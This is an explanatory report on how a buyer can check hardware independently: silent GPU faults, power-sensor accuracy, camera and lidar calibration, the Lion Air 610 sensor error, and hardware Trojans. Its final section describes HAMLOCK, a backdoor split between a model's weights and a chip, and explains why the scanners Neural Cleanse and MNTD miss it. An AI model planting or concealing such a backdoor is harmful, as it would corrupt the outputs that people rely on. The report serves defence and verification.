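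Meta reports that Hardware Sentinel outperforms the company's test-based methods by 41%, but it caught the fewest defective GPUs of any method in Zheng and colleagues' comparison. Hardware Sentinel depends on visible errors, and many defective GPUs produce none, which helps explain the difference. A method that works well across Meta's varied hardware and software may do poorly on one company's GPU training jobs, so a buyer shouldn't assume that a published ranking applies to its own system.

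The vendors publish less about how well their tests work. NVIDIA says a pass means the package completed the checks it reported, and that the installed version determines what those checks cover. NVIDIA gives no figure for recall. In the abstract of a talk at @Scale, an engineering conference, it describes silent errors as highly elusive and their effect on large-scale training as poorly understood. *LLM-PRISM* (2026), a study of permanent GPU faults, says their cumulative effect on the finished model is still largely unexplored.

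Companies that rent out or resell GPUs, such as Crusoe and Dell, warn customers more directly that the diagnostic can miss faults. In Crusoe's guide, *How-To Detect Silent Data Corruption in Distributed Training Jobs*, Kambli cautions that a clean result from NVIDIA's third test level doesn't rule out silent corruption, and recommends training a model two or three times on a suspect server and comparing the loss. This will find a GPU that fails often, but three runs would expose the one-in-50 fault described earlier only about 6% of the time. The buyer also has to make the training repeatable first.

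### What a smaller buyer can do

The car manufacturer can't collect 40 defective GPUs, but it can use parts of these methods. Wan and colleagues describe a test in which every machine loads the same model, performs one training step on the same data and returns the result. With 40 identical servers, the manufacturer could run this test many times overnight and look for any server whose result differs from the others. It should use its own scratch detector and real images, repeat the test every few months, and save the data and settings from any job that goes wrong.

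If a fault appears only when several servers work together, the manufacturer can locate it in two rounds using Wan and colleagues' method. The manufacturer numbers the servers from 0 to 39 and repeats the job on eight groups of five: 0 to 4, 5 to 9 and so on. It then repeats the job on eight new groups, each containing the servers whose numbers leave the same remainder when divided by eight. If server 13 is faulty, the error appears in the group 10 to 14 in the first round and in the group 5, 13, 21, 29 and 37 in the second, and only server 13 is in both. The method assumes a single faulty server whose error appears in both rounds, so an intermittent fault may need several attempts.

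### Faults that fleet studies miss

The large fleets may not represent the manufacturer's hardware. ByteDance runs GPUs under heavy load for months to train very large language models. Zheng and colleagues caution that the timing of failures depends on the GPU generation, cooling, workload and maintenance. A smaller company's GPUs may wear out more slowly, but it may run unusual programs that expose different flaws. The three ByteDance studies also come from the same company and may include some of the same GPUs, so they aren't three independent measurements.

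The studies can only count faults that someone noticed. Engineers found the defective GPUs because a job misbehaved or a test result differed from a known answer. A GPU that corrupts a few numbers but shows neither sign may even be used as a healthy reference for testing others. The published counts of defective GPUs are therefore minimums, and recall across all faults is probably lower than the reported figures.

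The studies are even less informative about deliberate faults, because the researchers were looking for accidental defects. If a saboteur altered a single GPU, replay could expose it only after it had produced a changed result. If every GPU of a design were altered, replay could miss the change altogether, as it can miss a shared design mistake. The absence of sabotage from these reports is therefore very weak evidence of how common it is.

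## Built-in power readings compared with outside meters

The Volkswagen case is a reason to compare a GPU's power draw under the vendor's benchmark with its draw under real work, but the comparison is useful only if the power figures are accurate. Buyers also rely on these figures to plan cooling and electrical supply. The figures usually come from a sensor the vendor put on the board and software the vendor wrote. Power draw is easier to check from outside than arithmetic faults inside the chip, because all the power reaches the card through a few wires.

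### How a GPU measures its own power

A typical GPU card takes up to 75 W from its slot and the rest from 12-volt cables. The current passes through a shunt resistor, a part with a very low, known resistance, on its way to the GPU chip. The voltage across the resistor is proportional to the current. With a resistance of 5 milliohms, 20 amps produce 0.1 volts. A monitoring chip measures this voltage, which gives the current, and multiplying 20 amps by the 12-volt supply gives 240 W.

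The GPU averages its measurements over a short window and passes a new value to the driver, usually ten to fifty times a second. A program called nvidia-smi displays the value. According to NVIDIA, the program relies heavily on a library called NVML, which other programs can also call directly.

Errors can enter at every step:

- If the resistance is 3% higher than its marking, every reading is 3% too high.
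- The sampling window may cover only part of the time between updates.
- Averaging smooths out short peaks and delays the reading.
- A driver update can change what the reading means.
- The reporting tool can miss values, or change the power draw by asking for them.

### The study of 70 GPUs

Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023) made the most thorough check of these sensors in *Part-Time Power Measurements*, testing more than 70 NVIDIA GPUs from 12 generations. They had physical access to about 20 and could compare those GPUs' readings with an outside meter. On the others, they ran a program that switched the GPU between high and low power at set intervals, and inferred the sensor's behaviour from its readings.

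If a reading averages the whole 100 milliseconds between updates, a load that repeats every 100 milliseconds should give a steady value halfway between high and low. The RTX 3090's readings were steady, but the A100's swung. The researchers then calculated which averaging window length would best reproduce the swings.

| GPU and reading | New value every | Time each value covers |
|---|---|---|
| V100 | 20 ms | 10 ms |
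| RTX 3090, "instant" | 100 ms | 100 ms |
| A100 | 100 ms | 25 ms |
| H100, "instant" | 100 ms | 25 ms |
| H100, default | 100 ms | 1,000 ms |
| GH200, "instant" | 100 ms | 20 ms |

The A100 reading and the H100's instant reading cover only 25% of the running time. On the GH200, which combines a GPU and a central processor, the instant reading also included the processor's power, although its name suggested otherwise. On the RTX 3090 and similar cards, the default reading was a one-second average, except in one driver version that used a 100-millisecond average.

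Suppose a GPU repeatedly draws 700 W for 50 milliseconds and then 100 W for 50 milliseconds, so its true average is 400 W. A sensor that covers 25 milliseconds in every 100 measures the same part of each cycle. Every reading is 700 W if that part falls within the busy half, or 100 W if it falls within the quiet half. In an hour the GPU uses 0.4 kilowatt-hours, but the readings add up to 0.7 or 0.1. If the sampling starts at a random point in the cycle, the chance of getting one of these extremes is one in two. More readings don't help, because the error is the same in all of them.

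Real loads rarely stay exactly in step with the sensor. If the load's cycle lasts 101 milliseconds, the measurement window shifts through it by one millisecond each time, and the average over about ten seconds is correct. Yang and colleagues create this shift deliberately by pausing for 25 milliseconds after each quarter of the repetitions. The window then covers a different quarter of the cycle after each pause, and the four quarters together average 400 W. On an A100 with a 100-millisecond cycle, the pauses reduced the typical scatter of the errors from as much as 30% to below 5%.

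The paper's full procedure runs four separate trials, each repeating a program 32 times or for at least five seconds, and discards the initial readings, when the reported power is still rising. For nine realistic programs, it reduced the average error in energy from 39% to about 5%. The paper reports this as a 35% improvement, meaning percentage points.

Most of the remaining 5% comes from the resistors. NVIDIA documented the accuracy as ±5 W, but Yang and colleagues found that the error grew with the load and was mostly within ±5%, which is 35 W on a 700 W GPU. Each card's readings rose almost exactly in line with its true power. A buyer can therefore use the sensor to tell which of two programs needs less power on one card, but not which of two similar cards draws less. The buyer needs an outside meter to correct the resistor error.

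The study's own meter had a rated error of ±0.5 amps, which is 4% of a 12.5-amp load, so part of the 5% may come from the meter. It also contained the same model of monitoring chip as many of the GPUs, though with its own resistor, so the two instruments were not fully independent.

These results are evidence of instrument error, not of intent. The resistor errors varied from card to card with no clear pattern by model or manufacturer, as expected from ordinary variation in parts. However, a vendor that wanted to understate power by 3% could hide the change in this variation. A buyer could look for it by averaging the errors measured on several dozen cards, since random errors would mostly cancel and a shared error would remain. The shared error might still be innocent, for example if all the resistors came from one bad batch.

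### Later tests

In *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks*, Kocher, Wassermann and colleagues (2025) traced one large error to the reporting tool rather than the sensor. They connected a calibrated power analyser to a server with four H100s and trained 500 image-recognition models on one of them. For each pass through the training data, they compared the energy reported by nvidia-smi with the analyser's figure. The correlation was only 0.64, where 1 would be perfect. The software should have collected ten readings a second, but in 39% of the passes it collected ten or fewer in about twelve seconds. When they read NVML directly in a smaller follow-up, the correlation was 0.99.

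A high correlation doesn't prove that a sensor is accurate, because readings that were all 5% too high would correlate just as well. The same caution applies to *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (Enskat and Wiesner, 2026), which found an almost perfectly linear relationship between the built-in power readings of two NVIDIA cards and the power of the whole machine. The built-in readings differed from the whole machine's power by a constant amount, which the paper attributes to the rest of the machine.

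A meter inside the server avoids this problem. *PowerSensor3* (van der Vlugt, Oostrum and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source device that measures the current and voltage on each supply to a card 20,000 times a second. Its parts cost less than €100. On an NVIDIA RTX 4000 Ada, the card's instant reading agreed fairly well with the device but missed brief dips, and the older averaged reading was useless for a two-second program. On an AMD W7700, the built-in readings matched the device closely. The tests covered only one card of each kind, so they don't show that AMD's sensors are better in general.

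Power readings on AMD's larger accelerators can also lag. McDaniel, Jantz and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Power and Energy Attribution on AMD GPU/APU-Based Exascale Nodes*, switched hundreds of them on and off in a regular pattern. On the MI250X, the averaged power reading took a few seconds to catch up with a sudden change. The GPU also updated an energy counter, which records the total energy used so far, every millisecond. Dividing the increase in the counter by the time elapsed gave power figures that followed the load closely.

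These figures were about 9% lower than those from sensors elsewhere in the server. Converting the supply to the chip's lower voltage should lose 5–10% of the power, which could explain the gap, but an error of a few per cent could also go unnoticed in this comparison. The server maker supplied the second set of sensors and had checked that they were accurate to within 5% on this system.

### What energy counters fix

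NVIDIA offers a similar counter on many of its GPUs. *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring* (Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues, 2026) reports that the H100's counter adds up energy continuously. If so, it solves the problem in the 100 W and 700 W example, because it doesn't miss busy periods between readings. It still can't correct the error from a resistor with the wrong value.

Researchers disagree about how far to trust the energy counter. *Minibatch persistency, eight years later* (2026) calls it exact, while *Optimizing CUDA like a Human* (2026) warns that the A100 and H100 counters can miss most of the running time. The second paper cites Yang and colleagues, but they tested the power readings, not the counter. *MelT* (2026) reports that the counter and the power readings agree to within 1%, but both come from the same board, so they could share an error. A buyer can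 settle the question for a particular GPU model by comparing the counter with an outside meter under an alternating load.

Some products have no energy counter. *The Energy Blind Spot* (2026) found no supported way to read the energy used by the central processor, the memory or the whole chip on NVIDIA's GB10, a small desktop AI chip. The vendor's list of features can also be wrong. On one Blackwell server card, nvidia-smi reported the counter as missing, but a direct NVML query returned a value.

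### How an outside meter earns trust

An outside meter needs checking too. A calibration laboratory applies known voltages and currents to the buyer's meter and records its errors. The laboratory's own standard is traceable to a national institute such as NIST through a chain of calibrations, and the uncertainty stated for each calibration includes that of the one before.

ISO/IEC 17025 is the international standard for the competence of testing and calibration laboratories. An accreditation body sends assessors to examine a laboratory's staff, methods, equipment and calculations. The body then publishes a scope, which lists the quantities and ranges that the accreditation covers and the smallest uncertainty the laboratory may claim. A laboratory accredited for direct voltage may not be accredited for the alternating-current power that a server draws, so the buyer should check the scope and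 not just the logo.

Calibration establishes a meter's accuracy only at the time of the test. Van der Vlugt and colleagues conclude that their device needs calibrating only once, because its average reading moved by just 0.09 W over 50 hours. That is too short a period to show how the device will behave after three years in a hot server. Their procedure also allows calibration against the server's own power supply, which would make the vendor's equipment the reference, a problem that using a laboratory supply avoids.

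An uncertainty budget lists everything that could make a measurement wrong and combines the contributions. Van der Vlugt and colleagues give this formula for the error in power:

√((U × E<sub>i</sub>)<sup>2</sup> + (I × E<sub>u</sub>)<sup>2</sup> + (E<sub>i</sub> × E<sub>u</sub>)<sup>2</sup>)

U is the voltage, I is the current, and E<sub>u</sub> and E<sub>i</sub> are their errors. For the device's 12-volt, 20-amp module, the worst-case errors are 0.0286 volts and 0.41 amps. At the full load of 240 W, the current error contributes 4.9 W and the voltage error 0.6 W, which combine to 5.0 W, or about 2%. At 60 W, the error is still about 4.9 W, or 8%.

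### Accepting or rejecting a server

Suppose the car manufacturer's contract says that a server must draw no more than 6,000 W while training the scratch detector. Its engineers connect an analyser like the one Kocher and colleagues used to the server's four power supplies and measure an average of 5,970 W over five runs. Their budget has three entries:

| Source of uncertainty | Contribution |
|---|---|
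| Analyser | 6 W |
| Variation between runs | 9 W |
| Room temperature | 17 W |
| Combined | 20 W |

The first entry comes from the analyser's accuracy, which is 0.07% of the reading plus 0.04% of the measuring range. This allows an error of up to 10.6 W across the four supplies. Dividing by √3, the usual conversion for such a limit, gives 6 W. The other two entries are assumptions for this example. The engineers add the squares of the three entries, take the square root, and double the result for about 95% confidence, which gives about 40 W.

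A guard band lowers the acceptance limit by this 40 W uncertainty, from 6,000 W to 5,960 W. The engineers therefore don't accept the server at 5,970 W, although the reading is below the contract limit. They also haven't proved that it breaks the contract, since there is only about a 7% chance that it actually draws more than 6,000 W.

Room temperature contributes most of the uncertainty, so a more accurate analyser would hardly help. If better temperature control reduced that contribution to 5 W, the acceptance limit would rise to 5,976 W and the same reading would pass. Guard bands reduce the buyer's risk of accepting a bad server but increase the vendor's risk of having a good one refused, so the contract should state the rule before testing starts.

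### MLPerf Power

MLPerf is a widely used set of AI benchmarks. *MLPerf Power* (Tschand, Raghunath Rajan and colleagues, 2024) explains that its power rules require companies submitting server results for inference, which means running a trained model, to use an external analyser approved by SPEC. A separate computer starts the test and records the analyser's readings. A trial run finds the highest voltage and current so that the analyser can use a suitable range. The measurement lasts at least 60 seconds, and shorter workloads are repeated to reach that minimum.

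The rules cover the whole system because processors, accelerators and network equipment are busy at different times. Measuring only the GPUs could make a server with a wasteful processor look efficient.

The rules for training are weaker. Connecting analysers to thousands of machines is impractical, so companies may use their own monitoring systems if they document the accuracy, and may estimate the power of network switches. Such systems can be wrong. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) compared readings from racks' power supplies with those from an oscilloscope and separate panel sensors, and found that the power supplies consistently read too high.

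Even when the analyser is approved, the submitting company chooses the machine and runs the test. MLPerf's reviewers check the submission and publish it with its documentation, but a buyer still has to measure the servers that arrive.

### What a wall meter cannot resolve

A meter at the wall measures a server's total power and can't separate one GPU from another, or from the fans. To estimate the power of one H100, Kocher and colleagues had to subtract the power of everything else in the server. They took the processor and memory figures from Intel's built-in sensors, so the result still depended on a vendor instrument. The unexplained power was 783 W when the server was idle and 941 W under a heavy processor load, and they settled on 811 W for normal work. The 158 W difference between idle and heavy load is about as large as the full range they saw in a single GPU, 146 to 305 W.

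Reading a server's built-in sensors can also change its total power use. Researchers at RWTH Aachen University measured this effect in *Accuracy Analysis of Power Sensors in Compute Servers* and found that it occurred partly because the GPU slowed down. The car manufacturer should therefore measure the wall power once with GPU monitoring switched off.

A wall meter can still catch some errors if the engineers start the same job on more and more GPUs. If the built-in readings rise by 2,000 W but the wall power rises by only 1,900 W, the built-in readings are probably too high, because the wall has to supply everything the GPUs use. A rise of 2,200 W at the wall is harder to interpret, since faster fans and losses in the power supplies could account for the extra 200 W. The engineers can check by fitting a meter to the supply wires of one card.

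## Cameras, lidar and other sensors: calibration against references the buyer controls

A buyer can check a power sensor with an outside meter because both measure the same single quantity. But calibrating a camera usually means estimating at least nine numbers at once, and an error in one can mask an error in another. The software also needs an object of known size as a reference, and the vendor often supplies it.

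### What calibration establishes

In the simplest model of a camera, an object of width W at a distance Z produces an image of width:

w = f × W / Z

Here f is the focal length in pixels. If f is 1,000 pixels, a board 300 mm wide and one metre away appears 300 pixels wide.

Calibration also finds where the lens axis meets the image and measures distortion, which is how far the lens shifts each point from its position in the simple model. Distortion grows quickly towards the edges. Under a typical formula for a moderately distorting lens, a point 100 pixels from the centre might move by 0.1 pixels and a point 500 pixels from the centre by 12.5. Testing only the middle of the picture therefore leaves distortion in the corners largely unchecked.

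Lidar measures distance by timing a laser pulse on its way to an object and back. Light travels about 30 cm in a nanosecond, so a timing error of one nanosecond changes the measured distance by about 15 cm. An error of 0.1 degrees in the beam's direction moves a point 100 metres away by about 17 cm.

When a machine combines several sensors, engineers also have to calibrate the sensors' clocks and their positions and angles relative to each other. If a camera timestamps its pictures 50 milliseconds late, a car travelling at 30 metres per second will have moved 1.5 metres by the recorded time.

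### Small residuals and wrong distances

To calibrate a camera, engineers photograph a printed chart from many angles. Using the chart's dimensions, software adjusts a model of the camera until the model closely predicts where every mark appears in every picture. The typical gap between the predicted and actual positions, called the residual or reprojection error, is the most common measure of a calibration's quality. A residual of a tenth of a pixel looks excellent.

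Suppose a chart labelled 300 mm wide is really 303 mm wide. An engineer holds it 1,010 mm from a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, so its image is 1,000 × 303 / 1,010 = 300 pixels wide. The software uses the labelled width and calculates a distance of 1,000 mm, which is about 1% too short. Its predicted image width still matches the measured width exactly, because a 300 mm chart at 1,000 mm would also appear 300 pixels wide.

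The same happens at every angle, because multiplying all sizes and distances by the same number leaves the picture unchanged. The residual is the same as it would be with a correct chart, no matter how many photographs the engineer takes.

The focal length and distortion still come out right, so a single camera may be little affected unless the engineers use the chart to convert pixels into millimetres, as the car manufacturer does for scratches. In a stereo pair, which measures distance by comparing the views from two cameras, the error becomes permanent. If the cameras are 200 mm apart, the software calculates a spacing of 198 mm, and an object 50 metres away seems half a metre closer than it is.

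An outside ruler reveals this mistake, as it does with scratches. The engineers can also measure the gap between the two cameras directly. *Can a Display Be Used for Rapid LiDAR-Camera Extrinsic Calibration?* (2026) makes a similar check by comparing a calibration program's estimates of the distances between cameras with the distances in the design drawings.

The residual can even fall while the calibration gets worse. Large charts bend, and *Modeling dynamic target deformation in camera calibration* (2021) tested several ways of allowing for this, with 50 calibrations for each method and chart. Allowing for bending reduced the residual for every chart. But on separate pictures of a chart lying still on the ground, the method that assumed a constant bend made predictions worse for one of the charts. Extra adjustable numbers let the software fit the calibration pictures more closely, whether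 or not those numbers describe the camera better.

*Inferring bias and uncertainty in camera calibration* (2021) describes how to estimate how much of the residual comes from systematic causes, such as a chart that isn't flat. It also shows that the standard formula understates the uncertainty when conditions aren't ideal. But this method can't detect a chart of the wrong size, because that error doesn't change the residual.

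In *Beyond Reprojection Error*, Ruppel, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) propose measuring errors in space instead of in the picture. Their software traces the line of sight from each pixel back to the chart and calculates how many millimetres it lands from the correct point. This is closer to what the user of a measuring camera needs to know, but it still relies on the chart's stated dimensions, so a uniform 1% error in them would go undetected here too. In simulations, a 20-sided target gave errors about 40% lower than a flat one. With real targets, the advantage depended on the targets being made very accurately.

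An error in one part of a calibration can also cause an error in another. A focal length that is slightly too long enlarges the predicted image, much as moving the camera forward would, so software may compensate by misplacing the camera. *Generalizable Target-Less Joint Intrinsic-Extrinsic Camera-LiDAR Calibration using Deep Pixel-Point Correspondences* (2026) reports an experiment in which a program that treated imperfect camera values as fixed misplaced the camera by 30.2 cm in the forward direction. The paper's own program, given the same values, had a total position error of 2.86 cm. When it estimated the camera values and the position together, its errors were still smaller than those of older programs that took the camera values as known.

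### Lion Air flight 610

On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the sea near Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. According to the final report by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, one of the aircraft's sensors had been reading about 21 degrees too high (*Aircraft Accident Investigation Report*, 2019).

An angle-of-attack sensor measures the angle at which air meets the aircraft. A small vane outside the fuselage turns with the airflow, and two devices inside, called resolvers, each measure how far it has turned. The aircraft had one sensor on each side. An engineer in Denpasar replaced the left one the day before the crash because the old one had an intermittent fault.

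The replacement was second-hand. Xtra Aerospace, a repair shop in Florida, had fitted a new vane to it in 2017, calibrated it and recorded satisfactory test results. The manufacturer's manual named a meter for reading the resolvers but allowed equivalent substitutes. Xtra used another model, which had an extra setting called relative mode that subtracts a fixed angle from every reading.

Investigators showed how this could produce a false pass. With the vane at zero, each resolver should read 45 degrees. They switched a meter to relative mode while it was reading 25 degrees, so it subtracted 25 from every later reading. They then turned each resolver until the meter showed 45, which left both at a true 70 degrees. The sensor passed the shop's remaining tests because those tests used the same meter in the same mode. The two resolvers also agreed, since both had the same error.

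The substitute meter was less precise than the recommended one (0.03 degrees against 0.004), but both figures are far too small to explain an error of 21 degrees. The more serious problem was that nobody had written instructions for the switch. The FAA, the American aviation regulator, had accepted the shop's argument that the meters were equivalent.

KNKT concludes that Xtra most likely miscalibrated the sensor, and that relative mode may have been the reason. It can't be certain, because searchers never found the sensor in the wreckage. The main evidence is that, from the first take-off after the replacement, readings from the two sides of the aircraft differed by 21 degrees.

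A simple check on the aircraft should have caught the error. The engineer in Denpasar didn't have the recommended test fixture, so he used an approved alternative, which was to move the vane to its centre and to both end stops and read the angle on an aircraft computer. He said the result was satisfactory but didn't record the values, and the photographs he supplied as evidence showed a different aircraft. When Boeing and American investigators later tried the same check on a sensor with a deliberate 33-degree error, the computer showed −31.9 degrees at the centre, outside the limit of ±5 degrees. The test used only the mechanical stops, an alignment pin and the aircraft's own display, so it needed no other calibrated instrument.

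The wrong reading was dangerous because of MCAS, an automated system that pushes the aircraft's nose down when the angle of attack seems too high. MCAS relied on only one sensor at a time. On the flight before the accident, the crew eventually switched off the electric controls MCAS used and landed safely. On the next flight, MCAS activated repeatedly and the crew lost control.

KNKT names nine contributing factors. It lists them in chronological order, without ranking them:

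1. Assumptions about how crews would respond to malfunctions, made during design and certification, followed industry guidelines but turned out to be wrong.
2. Because of these assumptions and an incomplete review of the effects in the cockpit, reliance on one sensor seemed appropriate and met the certification requirements.
3. MCAS relied on a single sensor, which made it vulnerable to a wrong reading.
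4. Manuals and training gave crews no guidance on MCAS.
5. Boeing had not correctly enabled an alert that should have shown the disagreement between the two sensors.
6. The replacement sensor was miscalibrated during the earlier repair, and the shop didn't detect this.
7. Investigators could not determine that the installation test was done properly, and the error remained undetected.
8. The aircraft's log didn't mention the continuous stall warning or the emergency checklist the previous crew had used, so the mechanics and the next crew lacked this information.
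9. The crew could not effectively manage the many alerts, the repeated MCAS activations and the distracting radio traffic.

Boeing has since changed MCAS to compare both sensors and to stay off if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more. The sensor's manufacturer added a test of the meter and its modes. The FAA (2019) revoked Xtra's repair certificate after finding that the shop had not kept to its list of approved repairs. According to a law firm's summary, Eckert Seamans' *FAA REVOKES REPAIR STATION CERTIFICATE OF XTRA AEROSPACE* (2019), the shop also could not show that it had adequate tools and test equipment.

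As with Hubble's mirror, the part passed its test on the same instrument that was used to set it. A buyer of repaired or recalibrated sensors should ask which instrument was used to set them and which to test them, then run one check that uses neither.

### Experiments with misaligned sensors

In experiments on driving software, researchers usually take recordings from a well-calibrated car and add an error of known size. *MambaFusion* (2026) did this with a program that finds objects by combining camera and lidar data. The researchers rotated the cameras' recorded positions and left the lidar alone. At half a degree, which the paper describes as realistic for vehicles in service, the program kept 96.7% of its normal score, or 98.1% with an added module that realigns the two kinds of data. At two degrees, the module raised the benchmark score by 6.5 points, compared with 1.6 when nothing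 was misaligned.

Although the loss was only 3%, a half-degree error moves an object 50 metres away by 44 cm. The result may also depend on which sensor the researchers moved. In *FlowCalib*, Tahiraj, Wittal and Lienkamp (2026) tested four object detectors with the lidar turned by three degrees, and then with the camera turned by three degrees the opposite way, so that the misalignment between the sensors was identical. The detectors lost much of their performance when the lidar was turned but little when the camera was, because they located objects mainly by lidar.

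A buyer who knows only that the camera and lidar disagree by three degrees can't tell how serious the problem is or which sensor to adjust. Many automatic correction programs always move the lidar data to match the camera. If a knock has shifted the camera but not the lidar, such a program will misalign lidar data that was correct.

*Auditing Targetless Camera-LiDAR Extrinsic Correction before Recursive Use* (2026) addresses part of this risk with a program that applies a correction only when its confidence is high enough. The paper tests the program against artificial errors and reports a negative result for an extension that used the corrections repeatedly to track a vehicle's movement. It does not claim that the method is safe to deploy.

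### Cross-checks between different sensors

Sensors that work on different principles are less likely to share an error. A lidar calculates distance from the speed of light and doesn't depend on the size of a printed chart, so it can expose the 1% mistake described earlier. At 10 metres, that mistake would put the stereo cameras off by 10 cm, which is more than the typical scatter of a few centimetres in a lidar's readings.

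This protection disappears if someone aligns both sensors to the same wrong reference. Suppose a workshop parks a car in front of a wall of markers to align its camera and lidar, but the car stands two degrees askew. The two sensors will agree, but both will point two degrees to one side. At 100 metres, that is an error of 3.5 metres, about the width of a motorway lane. The software could mistake a car in the next lane for one directly ahead and brake unnecessarily, or mistake a car directly ahead for one in the next lane and fail to brake.

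Programs that detect misalignment between a lidar and a camera in real time, such as the one in *Cal or No Cal?* (2025), would find nothing wrong with this car. The check needs a third reference that was not used in the alignment.

Tahiraj and colleagues use the car's own movement to detect a misaligned lidar. When a car drives straight ahead, a stationary object in front should come straight towards it. If the lidar points to one side, the object seems to drift sideways as it gets closer. They trained a program to recognise such patterns, using recordings to which they had added errors of 0.5 to 5 degrees.

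| Lidar's true condition | Share the program judged correctly |
|---|---|
| Aligned to within 0.4 degrees | 74% |
| Wrong by 0.5 to 1 degree | 80% |
| Wrong by 1 to 2 degrees | 80% |
| Wrong by 2 to 5 degrees | 90% |
| Tilted up or down only | 25% |

The last row shows a serious gap. Tilting the lidar up or down shifts the whole scene in nearly the same way, so the program has little to detect. Comparing the lidar's view with flat ground would probably work better for this error, and other researchers already use the ground to calibrate tilt.

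The false alarms would cause trouble in a large fleet. If 10 cars in 1,000 had misaligned lidars, one test of each car would flag about 9 of them, along with about 259 cars whose lidars were aligned correctly. Repeating the test on different roads should reduce the false alarms, unless something about a particular car or sensor keeps causing them.

The experiment also had two advantages that a real car lacks. The researchers removed moving objects using labels people had already added to the recordings, and they treated the recordings' original calibration as correct. If that calibration was slightly off, the program learned to treat the same error as normal.

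### Independent tests and standards

Lidar buyers have had few public comparisons. According to *Can you see me?*, an article from the international optics society SPIE, carmakers and government agencies have tested lidars but kept most of the results private, and products with similar advertised specifications often perform quite differently.

In 2022, researchers tested eight automotive lidars along a 200-metre course in a Florida field, using a more precise surveying lidar as the reference. ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International, a trade magazine, reports that the targets were matt surfaces that reflected 10% of the light, which makes them hard to detect. The results mostly agreed with the manufacturers' data sheets, and repeated readings scattered by 2.9 cm on average. But a bright reflector such as a road sign could hide a dark target beside it, which a data sheet based on isolated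 targets wouldn't show.

The test is less useful for choosing a product because the organisers published only combined results. They gave each lidar's figures only to its developer, according to SPIE's *Toward standard tests for automotive lidar systems*. A buyer can ask the vendor for these figures, and should be cautious if the vendor took part but won't share them.

The IEEE describes its published standard for automotive cameras, IEEE 2020-2024, as a set of objective test methods for image quality. Imatest's *IEEE 2020* lists seven areas, including noise, flicker, stray light and a check of the geometric calibration. Imatest sells camera-testing products and helped write the standard. This overlap is common in standards work, and Imatest's tools are still independent of the camera's maker.

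Someone has to run a standard's tests on the actual product, and commercial laboratories offer this service. Image Engineering's *Automotive Camera Testing*, for example, includes checks of calibration and distortion in wide-angle cameras. As with power meters, the buyer should confirm that the laboratory's accreditation covers the specific measurement.

Several common claims about sensors still have little public, independent evidence behind them:

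- **The range of a particular lidar model.** The Florida results don't name products.
- **Calibration that lasts for years.** The experiments above add artificial errors to good recordings, so they show what misalignment does but not how fast it develops.
- **Automatic recalibration in use.** On real vehicles, nobody knows the exact positions of the sensors. *Can a Display Be Used for Rapid LiDAR-Camera Extrinsic Calibration?* therefore had to use another calibration program as its reference, and the two could share an error.
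- **Synchronised clocks.** Both driving experiments changed only angles, and *Auditing Targetless Camera-LiDAR Extrinsic Correction before Recursive Use* explicitly leaves timing errors out.

The car manufacturer can test most of these claims on its own equipment. For its sixty cameras, it could buy a steel scale with a calibration certificate from another supplier, fix it to a door panel, and have each camera measure it in the centre and near all four corners of its image. A 100 mm length that reads as 99 mm in every camera suggests a bad chart, while a wrong reading in one corner of one camera suggests a lens problem. Repeating and recording the measurements every month would show whether any camera is drifting. To check the clocks, the engineers could flash a lamp in view of several cameras and compare the timestamps on their images.

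These checks are meant to catch accidental errors. Dishonest firmware could recognise a checkerboard chart and behave correctly only during the test, much as Volkswagen's software did with emissions tests. The manufacturer should therefore also test the sensor on ordinary parts, such as door handles and bolt holes, whose dimensions it has already checked with its own gauges.

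## Experiments with faults hidden in chips on purpose

A saboteur can build a trick like Volkswagen's into the circuits of a chip, where a software update can't remove it. A hardware Trojan usually has a trigger circuit that detects a chosen condition and a payload circuit that then does the harm. The payload might change a result, leak a secret key or shut the chip down.

Many people in the supply chain could hide a fault in a chip. At the design stage, a dishonest employee, a hacker or an outside company that supplies a ready-made block of circuitry could do it, according to *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2013). The factory could alter the chip during manufacturing, and someone could replace it with an altered copy during assembly or shipping. According to *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026),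 one employee with access to the design files could make the change alone, as could someone who intercepts the files on their way to the factory.

Which test to use depends on where the Trojan came from. A chip altered at the factory no longer matches its designer's drawings, but a Trojan in the design appears in the drawings too. If someone swaps chips during shipping, perhaps only a few in the order will differ.

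### Searching for a trigger

Most buyers rely on functional tests, which feed a chip inputs and compare its outputs with the correct ones. Suppose a Trojan activates only when one particular 64-bit number reaches a certain circuit. There are 2<sup>64</sup> possible numbers, so a tester who tried a billion a second would need about 585 years to try them all. After a year, the tester would have less than a 0.2% chance of having found the trigger.

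A hidden trigger needs very little circuitry. A circuit that recognises a fixed 64-bit number needs fewer than 130 simple logic gates, and a large chip has many millions. Three thousand chips working in parallel could try every 64-bit number in about ten weeks, but the saboteur could use a 128-bit number instead. That would roughly double the size of the circuit and multiply the search time by 18 billion billion.

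A functional test may catch an accidental defect, which often affects a whole range of numbers, but it can't exclude a Trojan.

### A backdoor split between a model and a chip

A backdoor in an AI model makes it give a wrong answer whenever the input contains a chosen mark, such as a coloured square in the corner of an image. An ordinary backdoor is entirely in the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so anyone who has the weights can look for it. Researchers at the University of Tennessee and the University of Florida designed an attack that puts only half of the backdoor in the weights (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025, *HAMLOCK*).

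In HAMLOCK, the saboteur adjusts a few of the model's neurons, the units that each calculate one number, to produce unusually high values when the mark is present. This doesn't change the model's answer, but a trigger circuit in the chip detects the high values, and a payload circuit then raises the score of the answer the saboteur wants.

Suppose the car manufacturer moved its scratch detector to custom chips inside the cameras, and sent its trained model to the chip maker for installation. A saboteur there could make the detector pass any door with a certain small sticker, however badly the door is scratched.

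Amgain and colleagues tested the attack on four standard image collections, including handwritten digits and traffic signs. With the altered chip, the one-neuron version produced the saboteur's answer for every marked image, and the three-neuron version did so for 93% to 100%. Without the altered chip, the same models gave that answer at most 0.6% of the time. Their accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than three percentage points.

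Two programs that scan models for backdoors, Neural Cleanse and MNTD, found nothing. Neural Cleanse searches for a small mark that changes the model's answer, and no such mark exists when the model runs without the altered chip. MNTD looks for statistical oddities, and the researchers believe that changing so few neurons created too few oddities to detect.

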